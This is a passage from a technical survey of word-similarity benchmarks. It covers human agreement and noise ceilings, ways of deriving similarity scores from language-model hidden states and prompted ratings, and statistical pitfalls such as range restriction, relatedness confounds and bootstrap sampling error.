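| SimVerb-3500 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Stanford Rare Word | 10 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| CARD-660, before rechecking | 8 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

The best model fell far short of pairwise agreement only on CARD-660. On WordSim-353 and Stanford Rare Word, the best models exceeded both pairwise agreement and the calculated rater-to-group agreement, but none of the best models on any dataset came close to a noise ceiling.

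One reason Hill and colleagues gave for building SimLex-999 was that models had reached the human ceiling on WordSim-353. The neural model they were looking at had a correlation of 0.71, which they considered only marginally below the rater-to-group agreement of 0.76. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) explicitly criticise this argument in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. They point out that if human agreement isn't a ceiling, the older datasets could have kept guiding the development of better models, and there was less need to pay for new ratings. A noise ceiling of 0.98 supports their criticism. But Hill and colleagues had another good reason to build a new dataset, since WordSim-353 mostly measures relatedness.

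Pilehvar and colleagues reasoned similarly about Stanford Rare Word. Several ready-made sets of word vectors scored higher than 0.40, and a method that filled in missing words from WordNet reached 0.62. They concluded that there was little room left for meaningful experiments. By the calculation above, a model could still improve from 0.62 to about 0.93, although some of that improvement would come from reproducing the raters' mistakes.

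Checking published figures against the formulas can also reveal errors. Gerz and colleagues originally reported a pairwise agreement of 0.84 for SimVerb-3500 and a rater-to-group agreement of 0.86. With ten raters, a pairwise agreement of 0.84 should give a rater-to-group agreement of about 0.91. Pilehvar and colleagues recalculated the pairwise agreement, got a different result, and learned from the dataset's makers that the correct value was 0.61. Pilehvar and colleagues don't mention the 0.86, but it can't be right either, because rater-to-group agreement can't exceed about 0.78 when pairwise agreement is 0.61.

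This correction undermines one of the claimed advantages of SimVerb-3500. Gerz and colleagues noted that the best model for the 222 verb pairs in SimLex-999 scored 0.73, while people agreed at 0.72. They presented their own dataset as free of this problem because its best model scored only 0.63, against a human figure of 0.84. But the corrected pairwise figure is 0.61, so the model's score had already passed human agreement on this dataset too. The dataset was still just as useful, because the model's score was far below the noise ceiling.

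Hill and colleagues' figures for the similarity subset of WordSim-353 are also odd. They give a pairwise agreement of 0.667 and an average correlation of 0.651 between one rater and the consensus. Averaging over more people should raise the correlation, and for 13 raters the formula gives about 0.80. Using ranks is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong or comes from a different calculation. The gap matters because Gerz and colleagues list a model that scores 0.79 on this subset, which is well above both published figures but about level with the calculated one.

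### What the 0.84 for MEN measures

As a substitute for measuring agreement among the MEN workers, two of the dataset's creators rated all its pairs themselves. Bruni and colleagues report that the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.68 with each other, and that their average correlated at 0.84 with the MEN scores. Only the 0.68 measures agreement between two people, because the 0.84 compares a two-person average with scores from a crowd.

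One of the two alone would probably have done less well. If their ratings have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.68, the average of the two has a variance of (1 + 0.68)/2, or 0.84. (That this is the same number again is a coincidence.) Averaging therefore raises the correlation with the crowd by a factor of 1/√0.84, and undoing it gives

0.84 × √(1.68/2) = 0.77.

This is the expected average for the two authors taken separately. It is also MEN's closest equivalent to rater-to-group agreement, although the authors and the crowd did different tasks, and two researchers who design such datasets are not typical raters. Hill and colleagues suspect that agreement between ordinary people would be somewhat lower than 0.68.

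The 0.84 reflects the use of only two raters. A third rater like the first two would have raised it to about 0.87, and the average of a large number of such raters would have reached about 0.93. Bruni and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the 0.84 can be taken as an upper bound on what models can realistically achieve.

The actual noise ceiling depends on how noisy the MEN scores are. Each score is the share of 50 comparisons that a pair won. If a pair would win a share p of all possible comparisons, its score has a variance of p(1 − p)/50 around p. This variance includes both the random choice of opponents and differences between workers, provided the comparisons are independent. If the true shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the noise has an average variance of 1/300 and the true shares have a variance of 1/12. The reliability is then 25/26, or 0.96, and the noise ceiling is 0.98.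 If the shares only run from 0.1 to 0.9, the ceiling is still between 0.96 and 0.97.

Bruni and colleagues' best model, which combined text and images, had a correlation of 0.78 with the scores of 1,000 test pairs. That is higher than the agreement between the two authors, about what one careful author would achieve, and lower than what the average of their ratings would achieve. It is also far below the noise ceiling, so most of the model's error was not due to noise in the scores.

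### Averaging when individuals barely agree

Averaging makes the most difference when individual judgements are very noisy. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen so that similar scenes were close together. In a separate session, the same people arranged 100 captions describing the photographs. Each arrangement gives a distance for every one of the 4,950 pairs.

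Simkova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.781 between the average matrix for the photographs and the average matrix for the captions. When they compared individuals' matrices instead, the average correlation was 0.161. Both correlations are between photographs and captions, so neither measures agreement among people doing a single task. They come from the same data and differ only in whether the averaging came before or after the comparison.

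An extension of the algebra shows that such a large difference is plausible. Let c be the correlation between one person's photograph matrix and another's caption matrix, and let r be the agreement between two people within either task. The averages of k people then correlate at

kc / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With k = 63 and c = 0.161, this comes to 0.781 if r is about 0.19. So people who agree very little individually can still produce averages that agree closely, because averaging preserves a weak shared pattern and removes most of the other variation.

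Suppose a model had a correlation of 0.5 with the averaged photograph matrix. With r at 0.19, one person's matrix would correlate with the average of the others at a little over 0.4, and the noise ceiling would be about 0.97. The model would therefore be somewhat better than a typical participant, with a lot of room for improvement. Comparing its score with 0.161 instead would make it look three times as good as people, while comparing it with 0.781 would make it look mediocre.

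### Noise and real disagreement

The derivation put everything that raters don't share into the individual part. Some of it is noise, such as a misread word or a slider left slightly too far right, but some of it is a lasting difference between people. Two people who disagree about how alike a knife and a fork are may each give the same answer again next week.

The distinction doesn't change the noise ceiling for a model scored on the consensus. A new sample from the same population would contain about the same mix of views on knives and forks, so the mean rating would be about the same. However, that mean may not describe anyone in the population. A model that gives knife and fork a middling score matches the consensus even if no individual thinks they are moderately similar.

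The distinction between real disagreement and noise does matter for predicting what a particular person will say. Researchers can estimate how much of the disagreement is real by having people rate the same items twice. Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.67, but each person's ratings correlate at 0.85 (an invented figure) with their own earlier ones. Noise then makes up 15% of the variance in one person's ratings, and lasting differences between people make up another 18%. A model that captures only the shared view could correlate with an individual's ratings at up to √0.67, or 0.82. One that also captures that person's lasting differences could reach √0.85, or 0.92.

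*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) compared how much people agreed with themselves and with each other when labelling the sentiment of tweets and other short texts. People agreed with themselves more than with others in all but one of 17 datasets, so part of the disagreement between people reflected real differences in judgement. The exception was a Spanish dataset with many poor-quality labels. The study's main hypothesis was that agreement between people approximates an upper bound for a program's performance.

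Richie and colleagues tested that idea by simulating two annotators who sorted items into two classes by the same rule, with some randomness. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the 100 test items. A simple statistical model learned from the training labels. On the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the annotators scored 0.58 against each other, while the model averaged 0.67 against them. The model scored higher because it had learned the shared rule and applied it without the randomness.

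In a second experiment, the annotators had different thresholds for assigning an item to the positive class, so some of their disagreement was real. The model's score still exceeded their agreement under a wide range of conditions, but not when the model lacked information important to the annotators' decisions. Richie and colleagues compared the model with individual annotators, not with a consensus, so averaged test scores can't explain the result. The result corresponds to the first row of the table for r = 0.67, where a perfect model reaches 0.82 against one rater, while a second rater reaches only 0.67. They also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems whose scores exceeded the agreement between their annotators.

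Scoring a model on single noisy judgements limits how well it can do. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that if the correct label for each item is only 60% certain, the expected accuracy is about 60% for people and machines alike. In its experiments, models beat people on the uncertain items, although they were much weaker on the items with reliable labels. Beating people on data with low agreement is therefore poor evidence of skill. Averaging the judgements of dozens of raters removes most of this limit, so the ceiling for SimLex-999 can be 0.99 even though any two people agree at only 0.67.

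Averaging can't remove mistakes that raters have in common. The formulas assume that raters' individual errors are unrelated, so they treat anything that many raters share as part of the truth. If most of the Stanford Rare Word raters didn't know that a bluejacket is a sailor, a new sample of similar people would also give bluejacket and submariner a low score. That score would count as reliable, and a model that knew the word would lose points for it. The gap of about five points between tricolour–flag and tricolor–flag is harder to explain. Given the average variance in this dataset, the gap is more than four times its standard error, so it probably isn't just chance.

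Raters can also become too dependent on one another. For CARD-660, rechecking raised pairwise agreement from 0.81 to 0.89. The corrected mistakes suggest that the original disagreement was largely noise, but the figures from before the rechecking are the safer basis for a noise ceiling because the raters were still independent.

Reliability also applies only to the population the raters came from. *SuperSim* cites a study of historical word meanings in which annotators who shared a background in historical linguistics agreed more with each other than a historical linguist and a non-expert did. Eight linguists can produce a very reliable consensus that differs from the general public's, and a model could match one well and the other badly. A single agreement figure does not show such differences between groups. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends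 reporting confidence intervals and analysing where annotators disagree.

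## Computing similarity from a network's internal states

To compute the similarity of "cat" and "dog" from a language model's hidden states, a researcher has to choose a vector for each word and then compare the two vectors, usually by their cosine. There are many vectors to choose from, because the model computes a different hidden state for "cat" in every layer and almost every sentence. Two people can therefore test the same model on the same word pairs and report very different correlations with human ratings.

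### Vectors that ignore context

The oldest procedure, which uses static word vectors, avoids most of these choices. A program such as word2vec, GloVe or fastText learns one row of numbers for each word, based on which words occur near each other in a large body of text. The similarity score for "cat" and "dog" is the cosine of their two rows. Because each word has only one row, "bank" has the same numbers in a text about rivers as in a text about money.

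*One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) reports how well these older vectors correlate with the consensus scores. On SimLex-999, the correlation was 0.37 for GloVe, 0.42 for fastText and 0.44 for word2vec. They did much better on the two datasets that reward relatedness. GloVe reached 0.52 and word2vec 0.70 on WordSim-353, and all three scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on MEN. Numberbatch, which adds a hand-built network of facts about concepts, scored 0.64 on SimLex-999.

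Even these simple scores vary. Ranjan's abstract gives 0.40 for word2vec instead of 0.44, and *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.46 for fastText instead of 0.42. The same name can refer to vectors trained on different texts, and researchers also compare the vectors in different ways.

A language model also has a table of this kind, the input embedding, which holds each token's vector before any layer has changed it. One can look up "cat" and "dog" there and compute their cosine as before. But each row belongs to a token, so a word that the model splits into fragments has no row of its own. One can average the fragments' rows, though the row for "app" is shared by every word that contains this fragment, not only "cappuccino". *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026)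 leaves the input embedding out of its analysis because such vectors tend to reflect a word's identity more than its meaning in context.

### Vectors from a running model

To use the rest of the network, one has to give the model some text and read out the hidden state at the word. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, compare three ways of doing this. If h(w, c) is the hidden state of word w in text c at some layer, the vector for w is one of these:

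- word alone: h(w, no other text)
- fixed sentence: h(w, "What is the meaning of the word w?")
- average: (h(w, s₁) + h(w, s₂) + … + h(w, s₅₀)) / 50

For the average, s₁ to s₅₀ are sentences that contain the word, drawn at random from a large collection of web pages. The vectors for cat and dog therefore come from different sets of fifty sentences. Tikhomirova and Wulff chose fifty because more sentences brought little improvement in their trials.

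Giving the model only the word is the simplest method and often the worst, probably because models rarely see one-word texts in training. Ranjan measured the effect in seven text embedding models, which are networks that turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search engines. The commercial ones return only that vector, so the user can't choose a layer. The table shows the correlations with SimLex-999 for five of the seven models.

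| Model | cat | cat, with a space before it | meaning: cat | Represent the semantic concept: cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| embed-english-v3.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| voyage-3 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

When given bare words, voyage-3 appears to have learned nothing about similarity, but adding a short instruction brings it close to the other models. For some models, even adding a space before the word changes the results. Ranjan attributes this to differences between tokenizers, some of which treat a word with a space before it as a different token, while others discard the space. Qwen3-Embedding-8B also did worse on bare words than all-mpnet-base-v2, a far smaller model, so a low score on bare words is weak evidence of how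 capable a model is.

No wording is best in every case. The instruction in the last column gave embed-english-v3.0 its highest score on SimLex-999 but lowered its score on WordSim-353 from 0.72 to 0.65. Ranjan also picked the best wording for each model using the same pairs that produced the reported scores, so the improvements are somewhat larger than they would be on new pairs.

With a fixed sentence, only the word changes, so the surrounding text can't make "cat" and "dog" look different. The word's position in the sentence still matters, because in models that generate text, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the question above, the model has already processed "What is the meaning of the word" when it reaches "cat". If the question came after the word, it would not affect the word's hidden state.

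This also affects words of several tokens. Schiekiera and colleagues average the hidden states of all the word's tokens, as do Tikhomirova and Wulff. In a model that reads from left to right, this average includes the state at the first token of "daffodil", where the text could still have continued as a different word. Using only the last token's state avoids this, but that one state then has to represent the whole word.

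Averaging over natural sentences makes the result less dependent on any one context, but it also mixes meanings. The fifty sentences for "crane" will include some about birds and some about machines, so the averaged representation matches neither meaning.

Xu and colleagues avoid the ambiguity of words by giving the model a description instead of the word, such as "Earth's natural satellite", followed by an arrow. The prompt begins with several examples of a description and an arrow followed by the right word. The concept's vector is the hidden state at the final arrow, just before the model would answer "moon". With 72 examples, the cosine similarities between LLaMA3-70B's vectors had a correlation of 0.776 with the human ratings in SimLex-999.

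That is about equal to the 0.78 agreement between an individual rater and the others' average, and well above the result for the older word vectors, though still far from the noise ceiling of about 0.99. But the raters took a different test. A description usually includes what kind of thing the concept is, which is most of the information needed to judge similarity, and it also makes clear which meaning of the word is intended. The result shows that the model can turn descriptions into vectors with human-like distances, but not that the hidden state at the word "moon" has the same property.

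The number of examples before the description also changes the result. Xu and colleagues computed the similarities among all their concepts with different numbers of examples and correlated each set with the one from 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24, so the model's ordering of concepts becomes fairly stable only after a good deal of context.

### Choosing a layer

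Each of these methods produces one vector per layer, and a model may have more than sixty layers. Many researchers use the last layer, which Tikhomirova and Wulff's results suggest is a poor default. They used hidden states from ten models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, to predict 58 properties of single words, such as how concrete or how pleasant people find them. For each layer, they fitted a linear formula, measured how much of the variation it predicted in words left out of the fitting, and subtracted the result for shuffled ratings. The last layer did not score highest for any property in any model.

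These are properties of single words, so the best layer for them may not be the best layer for similarity between words. Schiekiera and colleagues studied pairs, using 5,000 common nouns and eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the cosines in every layer with similarities derived from the same model's answers in a word-choice task. The match was best about 30% of the way through the network when the vectors came from a fixed prompt, and about 72% of the way through when they came from fifty natural sentences. In a 32-layer model, these are roughly layers 10 and 23.

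Whether similarity "is in the middle layers" therefore depends on the text around the word. It may also depend on the position in the text where the hidden state is taken. Xu and colleagues got their high score from the second-to-last layer, but they took the hidden state at an arrow, where the model is about to produce the word rather than processing it as input.

The two 2026 studies' results also differ on which context works best. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's study, averages over natural sentences did better than the fixed sentence, and both did better than the word alone. In Schiekiera and colleagues' study, the averages did worst, with a mean correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.43 to 0.46 for the fixed prompts. The cosines from fixed prompts also agreed better with those from fastText, which involves no task (0.21 against 0.15), so the prompts' resemblance to the word-choice task is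 probably not the only reason they did better.

A more likely reason is that the two studies used the vectors differently. A fitted formula can give near-zero weight to the parts of a vector that reflect the topics of the fifty sentences, whereas a cosine counts those parts as much as any others of the same size. If this is the reason, averages may contain more information about words and still be worse for computing a cosine.

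Without a good theory of which layer to use, a researcher can fix the layer in advance, choose it on a separate set of pairs, or report all layers. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores inflates the reported score.

### When the cosine misleads

Cosine similarity works well if the vectors differ in direction mainly because the words differ in meaning. This is often not the case in language models, whose hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even "cat" and "volcano" can have a high cosine.

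High cosines alone would do no harm here, since the Spearman correlation uses only the order of the pairs. The trouble is that crowding can change the order. Let μ be the average vector over many words, and write the vector for cat as μ + a and the one for dog as μ + b. The sum of products in the numerator of the cosine is then

(μ + a) · (μ + b) = |μ|² + μ·a + μ·b + a·b.

Only the last term compares what is specific to cat with what is specific to dog. The two terms before it each depend on only one of the words. If μ is large, a word close to the average direction has high cosines with almost every other word.

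Centring removes this effect by subtracting the average from every vector:

x′ = x − μ.

Schiekiera and colleagues do this separately for every model, layer and type of context, using the average over their 5,000 nouns. If the average comes only from the words in the test, a pair's score depends on which other pairs are in the dataset.

A second problem is that a few entries of the vector can be so large, or vary so much, that they decide the cosine by themselves. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls them "rogue dimensions" in its subtitle (*All Bark and No Bite*, 2021), and centring doesn't get rid of them. Standardising does, by also dividing each entry by its standard deviation over the vocabulary:

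zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

An invented example with two entries per vector shows the difference. Cat is [10, 3], dog is [3, 3] and daffodil is [10, −1]. The second entry separates animals from plants, while the first varies widely for reasons unrelated to meaning. Over the whole vocabulary, the first entry has an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 5, and the second has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

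| Vectors | Cosine of cat and dog | Cosine of cat and daffodil |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Centred | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Standardised | 0.90 | −0.87 |

The original cosines put cat closer to daffodil than to dog. Centring spreads the values out, but only standardising corrects the order, because after centring the first entry still varies five times as much as the second.

Standardising treats each entry separately, so a direction that is spread over many entries can still dominate. Whitening deals with this by using the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the entries vary together:

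x″ = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).

After whitening, the vectors vary equally in every direction and no two entries are correlated. This enlarges directions that contain little except noise. Whitening also requires many more words than the vectors have entries. SimLex-999 has only 1,028 distinct words, while the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model have 4,096 entries, so Σ has no inverse. If the vectors are linearly independent, using the pseudoinverse, the standard substitute, makes every pair of words exactly equally similar, which leaves no ordering to compare.

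A milder option is to centre the vectors and remove only the few directions in which they vary most. If u₁ to u₇ are the seven strongest directions, each of length 1, the corrected vector is

x′ − (u₁·x′)u₁ − … − (u₇·x′)u₇.

How much a correction matters depends on the text. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared LLaMA2's cosine similarities for noun compounds before and after standardising. The two sets had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 in natural English sentences, so the order hardly changed. The correlation was 0.93 in neutral Portuguese sentences but only 0.65 in neutral English sentences, where standardising changed the order considerably.

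A correction that changes the similarity ranking doesn't necessarily improve it, and noun compounds don't come with the similarity ratings needed to check. Computing the correlation with human ratings with and without the correction shows whether it helps. *All Bark and No Bite* makes this comparison for centring, standardising and removing the top seven directions, using vectors averaged over many sentences. It averages the correlations across four datasets, including SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500. Anyone interested in similarity needs the separate correlation for each dataset, because a correction could improve the match with relatedness and worsen the match with similarity.

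The same comparison includes an alternative to the cosine that ranks the entries within each vector and correlates the two sets of ranks, so an enormous entry affects the result only through its rank. Xu and colleagues also tried this measure, and concluded from the human data that the cosine reflected similarity, while the rank-based measure reflected both similarity and association.

Word frequency may also distort the similarity scores. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that a word's frequency is easy to read from hidden states, especially in the early layers. Since the cosine depends on the whole vector, two rare words may score as more similar than a rare and a common one, whatever they mean. Frequency also affects how good the vectors are. In Schiekiera and colleagues' study, the match between cosines and word choices rose from 0.37 for the rarest third of the nouns to 0.47 for the most common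 third. Centring and standardising don't target frequency, so it needs its own check, such as comparing only pairs of words that are about equally common.

### Asking the model for a rating

An easier way to get a similarity score for cat and dog from a chatbot is to ask for one. The answers often agree with human ratings better than cosines do. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 659 word pairs that people had rated for both similarity and relatedness. Cosines between text-embedding-3-large embeddings of the bare words had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 with the similarity ratings. Ratings from prompted language models had a mean Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings.

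The gap is partly due to the set-up. The two figures come from different models and different kinds of correlation, and a prompt would probably have improved the cosines. Xiao and colleagues also chose their instructions by testing them on these same pairs. The mean correlation fell to 0.82 when the models had to give the numbers before their reasons, and it was 0.84 with bare definitions instead of a full rating guide. Prompted ratings therefore also depend on the wording, though much less here than the cosines did in Ranjan's experiments.

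In an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis* (2024), Ogg and Wolmetz asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of all pairs of 67 words from 0 to 100. They gave the models names such as Ms. Garcia or Dr. Kim to simulate different participants, and set them to vary their answers more than usual. GPT-4's average ratings correlated at 0.70 with the average human ratings, compared with 0.46 for GPT-3.5. The humans had rated relatedness rather than similarity, which may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

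Ogg and Wolmetz also correlated individual participants with each other. GPT-4's simulated participants were too uniform, and no model reproduced both the range and the median of the agreement found among people. For measuring agreement, running one model twenty times with different names in the prompt is evidently closer to asking one person twenty times than to asking twenty people.

Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, treated repeated answers this way. They had five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 Mandarin words, individually rather than in pairs, on ten scales such as emotion, animacy and causality. Each model did the whole task five times with identical prompts, and correlations between its repeats ranged from 0.75 to 0.89. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five repeats has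 a reliability of 0.94 to 0.98, so very little random variation remains.

Hong and colleagues then compared each model's averages with each of 20 human raters separately. They looked at both the individual scales and the relationships between scales, such as whether words rated high for animacy are also rated high for emotion. GPT-3.5 was clearly less like the human raters than the other four models. Agreement rose with model size overall, but not significantly for emotion or animacy. None of the five models is a current flagship, and ranking them by size relies on outside estimates because OpenAI hasn't published the sizes.

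A correlation of 0.89 between repeats shows that a model is consistent, but it can't replace a measure of agreement between raters. Averaging more repeats also won't remove peculiarities that appear in every repeat.

Prompted ratings are evidence about the model's behaviour, not about a particular internal feature, even when they closely match people's ratings. The model processes the instruction, both words and the rating scale through all its layers, and any part of the network may contribute to the rating. It might also reproduce a published rating from its training data. Showing that the model rates cat and dog as similar therefore doesn't support a claim that certain neurons represent cats, because the model might give the same rating even if those neurons played no part.

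Schiekiera and colleagues measured how closely models' behaviour matches their hidden states. In their word-choice task, a model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most related to it, repeating this until it had compared the noun with the rest of the vocabulary. Two nouns counted as similar if the model made similar choices for both. The correlation between these similarities and the cosines of the model's own hidden states averaged 0.43 across models, layers and contexts. When the models instead named five words that came to mind, the correlation was only 0.18. Both comparisons used the same hidden states, so the difference came from the task.

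By comparison, the average cosines of the other seven models had a correlation of 0.74 with a model's own cosines. Other networks' hidden states predicted a model's internal similarities much better than the model's own answers did. The word choices added only a little information that the other models lacked. As Schiekiera and colleagues point out, even a strong correlation wouldn't show that a hidden state causes the behaviour. Showing that requires changing the internal activity and checking whether the model's choices change as predicted.

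## What moves the correlation besides the match between concepts

Even after a researcher has chosen a layer, a context and a way of comparing vectors, the same word vectors can give correlations with human ratings that differ by 0.3 or more from one list of word pairs to another. Other influences, such as reporting only the best of many layers, usually have a smaller effect but are harder to detect from a published correlation.

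### The range of the pairs

If half the pairs in a list are near-synonyms and the other half are unrelated words, a model that ranks every near-synonym above every unrelated pair, but orders the pairs within each half at random, will have a Spearman correlation of about 0.75 with the human ratings. If the list has three equal bands and the model gets only the order of the bands right, the correlation is about 0.89. For k equal bands it is 1 − 1/k². A model can therefore score highly while ordering pairs within the same band, such as cat–dog and cat–horse, at random.

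The opposite happens when the pairs cover a narrow range, which statisticians call range restriction. Suppose that human and model scores both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at r. The model score is then r times the human score, plus an error with a variance of 1 − r². Now keep only pairs whose human scores have a smaller standard deviation, u. The errors are as large as before, but the part that follows the human scores now has a variance of only r²u². The new correlation is

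r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Fedzechkina and colleagues report a correlation of r = 0.79 for their largest model. Halving the spread of the human scores (u = 0.5) would lower it to 0.395 / √(0.376 + 0.156), or about 0.54, and doubling the spread would raise it to 0.93. The formula is for Pearson correlations and assumes a straight-line relationship with equally large errors across the range, so it is only a rough guide to Spearman correlations.

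Agreement among people falls too, as it does on the Stanford Rare Word dataset, so a model's score on one list can't be compared with human agreement on another. The simplest remedy is to compute the model's score and human agreement on the same pairs, and to report both for parts of the range, such as the most similar third, as well as the whole. *Just Rank* (2022) proposes a test called EvalRank that uses only highly similar pairs, instead of pairs from all levels of similarity.

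The correlation also depends on the parts of speech in the word list. A word2vec model that Hill and colleagues trained on Wikipedia had a correlation of 0.48 on the adjective pairs in SimLex-999, 0.38 on the nouns and 0.27 on the verbs. Adding more verbs would therefore have lowered its overall correlation.

### Relatedness scored as similarity

The static word vectors that Ranjan tested did much better on WordSim-353 and MEN, which give high scores to related words, than on SimLex-999. Hill and colleagues found the same with three old sets of word vectors, though the size of the gap varied.

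| Word vectors | WordSim-353 | MEN | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Collobert and Weston | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| word2vec | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

In *Grounding word representations in the visual world* (Baroni, 2015), vectors learned from text scored 0.70 on MEN and 0.33 on SimLex-999, a gap similar to word2vec's. Learning from images as well raised the scores to 0.75 and 0.37, which left the gap about the same.

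MEN and SimLex-999 also differ in their words, their range and the task raters did, so relatedness may not explain the whole gap. Hill and colleagues therefore tested the models on the 333 SimLex-999 pairs with the strongest word associations. Word2vec's correlation fell from 0.41 on the full dataset to 0.26 on these pairs, and Collobert and Weston's fell from 0.27 to 0.07. The correlation fell less, from 0.45 to 0.35, for a version of word2vec that learned from grammatically linked words instead of nearby ones.

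These drops may occur because a model can gain some credit on the full list by ranking associated pairs above unassociated ones. This helps much less among the 333 pairs, where association is always strong. Range restriction is probably not the reason. Human scores for the 333 pairs run from 0.23 out of 10 for shrink and grow to 9.80 for vanish and disappear. For range restriction alone to explain word2vec's drop, the standard deviation of these scores would have to be about 40% smaller than in the full list.

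A cleaner remedy is to collect both kinds of rating for the same pairs. For *SimRelUz* (2022), an Uzbek dataset, eleven native speakers rated every pair separately for similarity and relatedness. The English pairs that Xiao and colleagues used also have both ratings, though relatedness there covers only things with complementary roles in the same scene, such as coffee and mug. Cosines from text-embedding-3-large correlated at 0.35 with similarity but only 0.18 with relatedness, while those from BERT, an older language model, correlated about equally with both (0.23 and 0.24). Distance in WordNet correlated at 0.62 with similarity and −0.37 with relatedness.

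With both ratings, one can compute a partial correlation, which measures how well the model matches similarity once relatedness is held constant. If the model correlates at a with similarity and at b with relatedness, and the two ratings correlate at c, the partial correlation is

(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)).

In an invented example, a model's scores correlate at 0.5 with human similarity ratings and 0.7 with human relatedness ratings, and the two sets of ratings correlate with each other at 0.65. The model's partial correlation with similarity, controlling for relatedness, is only 0.08, so nearly all of the apparent match with similarity came from relatedness. Researchers can do the same calculation with SimLex-999, because its file lists an association strength for every pair. But those strengths can come from little more than ten volunteers per word, and controlling for a noisy measure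 of association removes only part of association's influence.

### One property behind much of the agreement

A model might also agree with people mainly because both separate concrete words from abstract ones. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, tested this with 40 German nouns. Forty participants saw the nouns in groups of three and picked the odd one out. Iaia and colleagues used the choices to calculate a distance for each of the 780 pairs of nouns, then compared those distances with the cosine distances between models' word vectors.

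The Spearman correlation was 0.53 for word2vec, 0.51 for fastText, 0.37 and 0.24 for two sizes of BERT, and 0.14 for GPT-2. Iaia and colleagues used only the input embeddings of BERT and GPT-2, so the low figures don't measure how well their hidden states would have performed.

They then removed concreteness from the vectors, a procedure called ablation. Using over 700 words, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a word's vector from its concreteness rating c. For each test noun, they subtracted the prediction from the actual vector x:

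x′ = x − (p + cq),

where p and q are the fitted vectors. Finally, they recomputed the distances and the correlation with the human data. The correlation fell by 20.6% on average, and by 26% for word2vec, which takes it from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, word length or similarity in spelling changed the correlations by less than 7.6%.

A fifth is a large share for a single number per word to account for, though most of the agreement remained. The share would probably be smaller for an ordinary list of nouns, because Iaia and colleagues sorted a pool of nouns into clusters, chose the one in which concreteness varied most, and deliberately included nouns from both extremes. They used only words of five to nine letters, so length could have little effect. Their method also removes only what a linear formula can predict.

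It is also hard to be sure that concreteness is responsible. Among the 40 nouns, concreteness correlates at 0.93 with imageability, which is how easily a word calls up a mental picture. Removing imageability also significantly lowered the correlation with human judgements for every model except word2vec, though by less than removing concreteness did.

Researchers can ablate any property that has a rating for each word. If removing one property nearly eliminates the correlation, the representation matches people on that property and little else.

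### Sampling error, in pairs and in people

A correlation from one list of pairs estimates what other lists of the same kind would give. Batchkarov, Kober and colleagues (2016), in *A critique of word similarity*, measured the precision of such estimates with a bootstrap. For a list of 999 pairs, this means drawing 999 pairs at random from the list, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the correlation. They did this 500 times per dataset, using the same word2vec vectors each time.

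| Dataset | Pairs | Mean correlation | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Charles | 30 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.29, 0.95 |
| Rubenstein and Goodenough | 65 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.50, 0.87 |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.53, 0.75 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.23, 0.39 |
| MEN | 3,000 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.64, 0.70 |

The smallest dataset, Miller and Charles's pairs, is nearly useless for judging a model. Even random vectors reached a correlation of 0.55 on one sample of those pairs.

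Batchkarov and colleagues also proposed checking a dataset by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the vectors and requiring the correlation to fall steadily. The two smallest datasets failed. Le (2017), in *A Critique of a Critique of Word Similarity Datasets*, repeated the procedure on synthetic datasets of the same sizes, and the small ones failed again when there were only a few noise samples per level. With 500 samples the curves became much smoother, and the same dataset could pass in one run and fail in another. Le concluded that the check seems to reflect only dataset size, which the bootstrap already takes into account.

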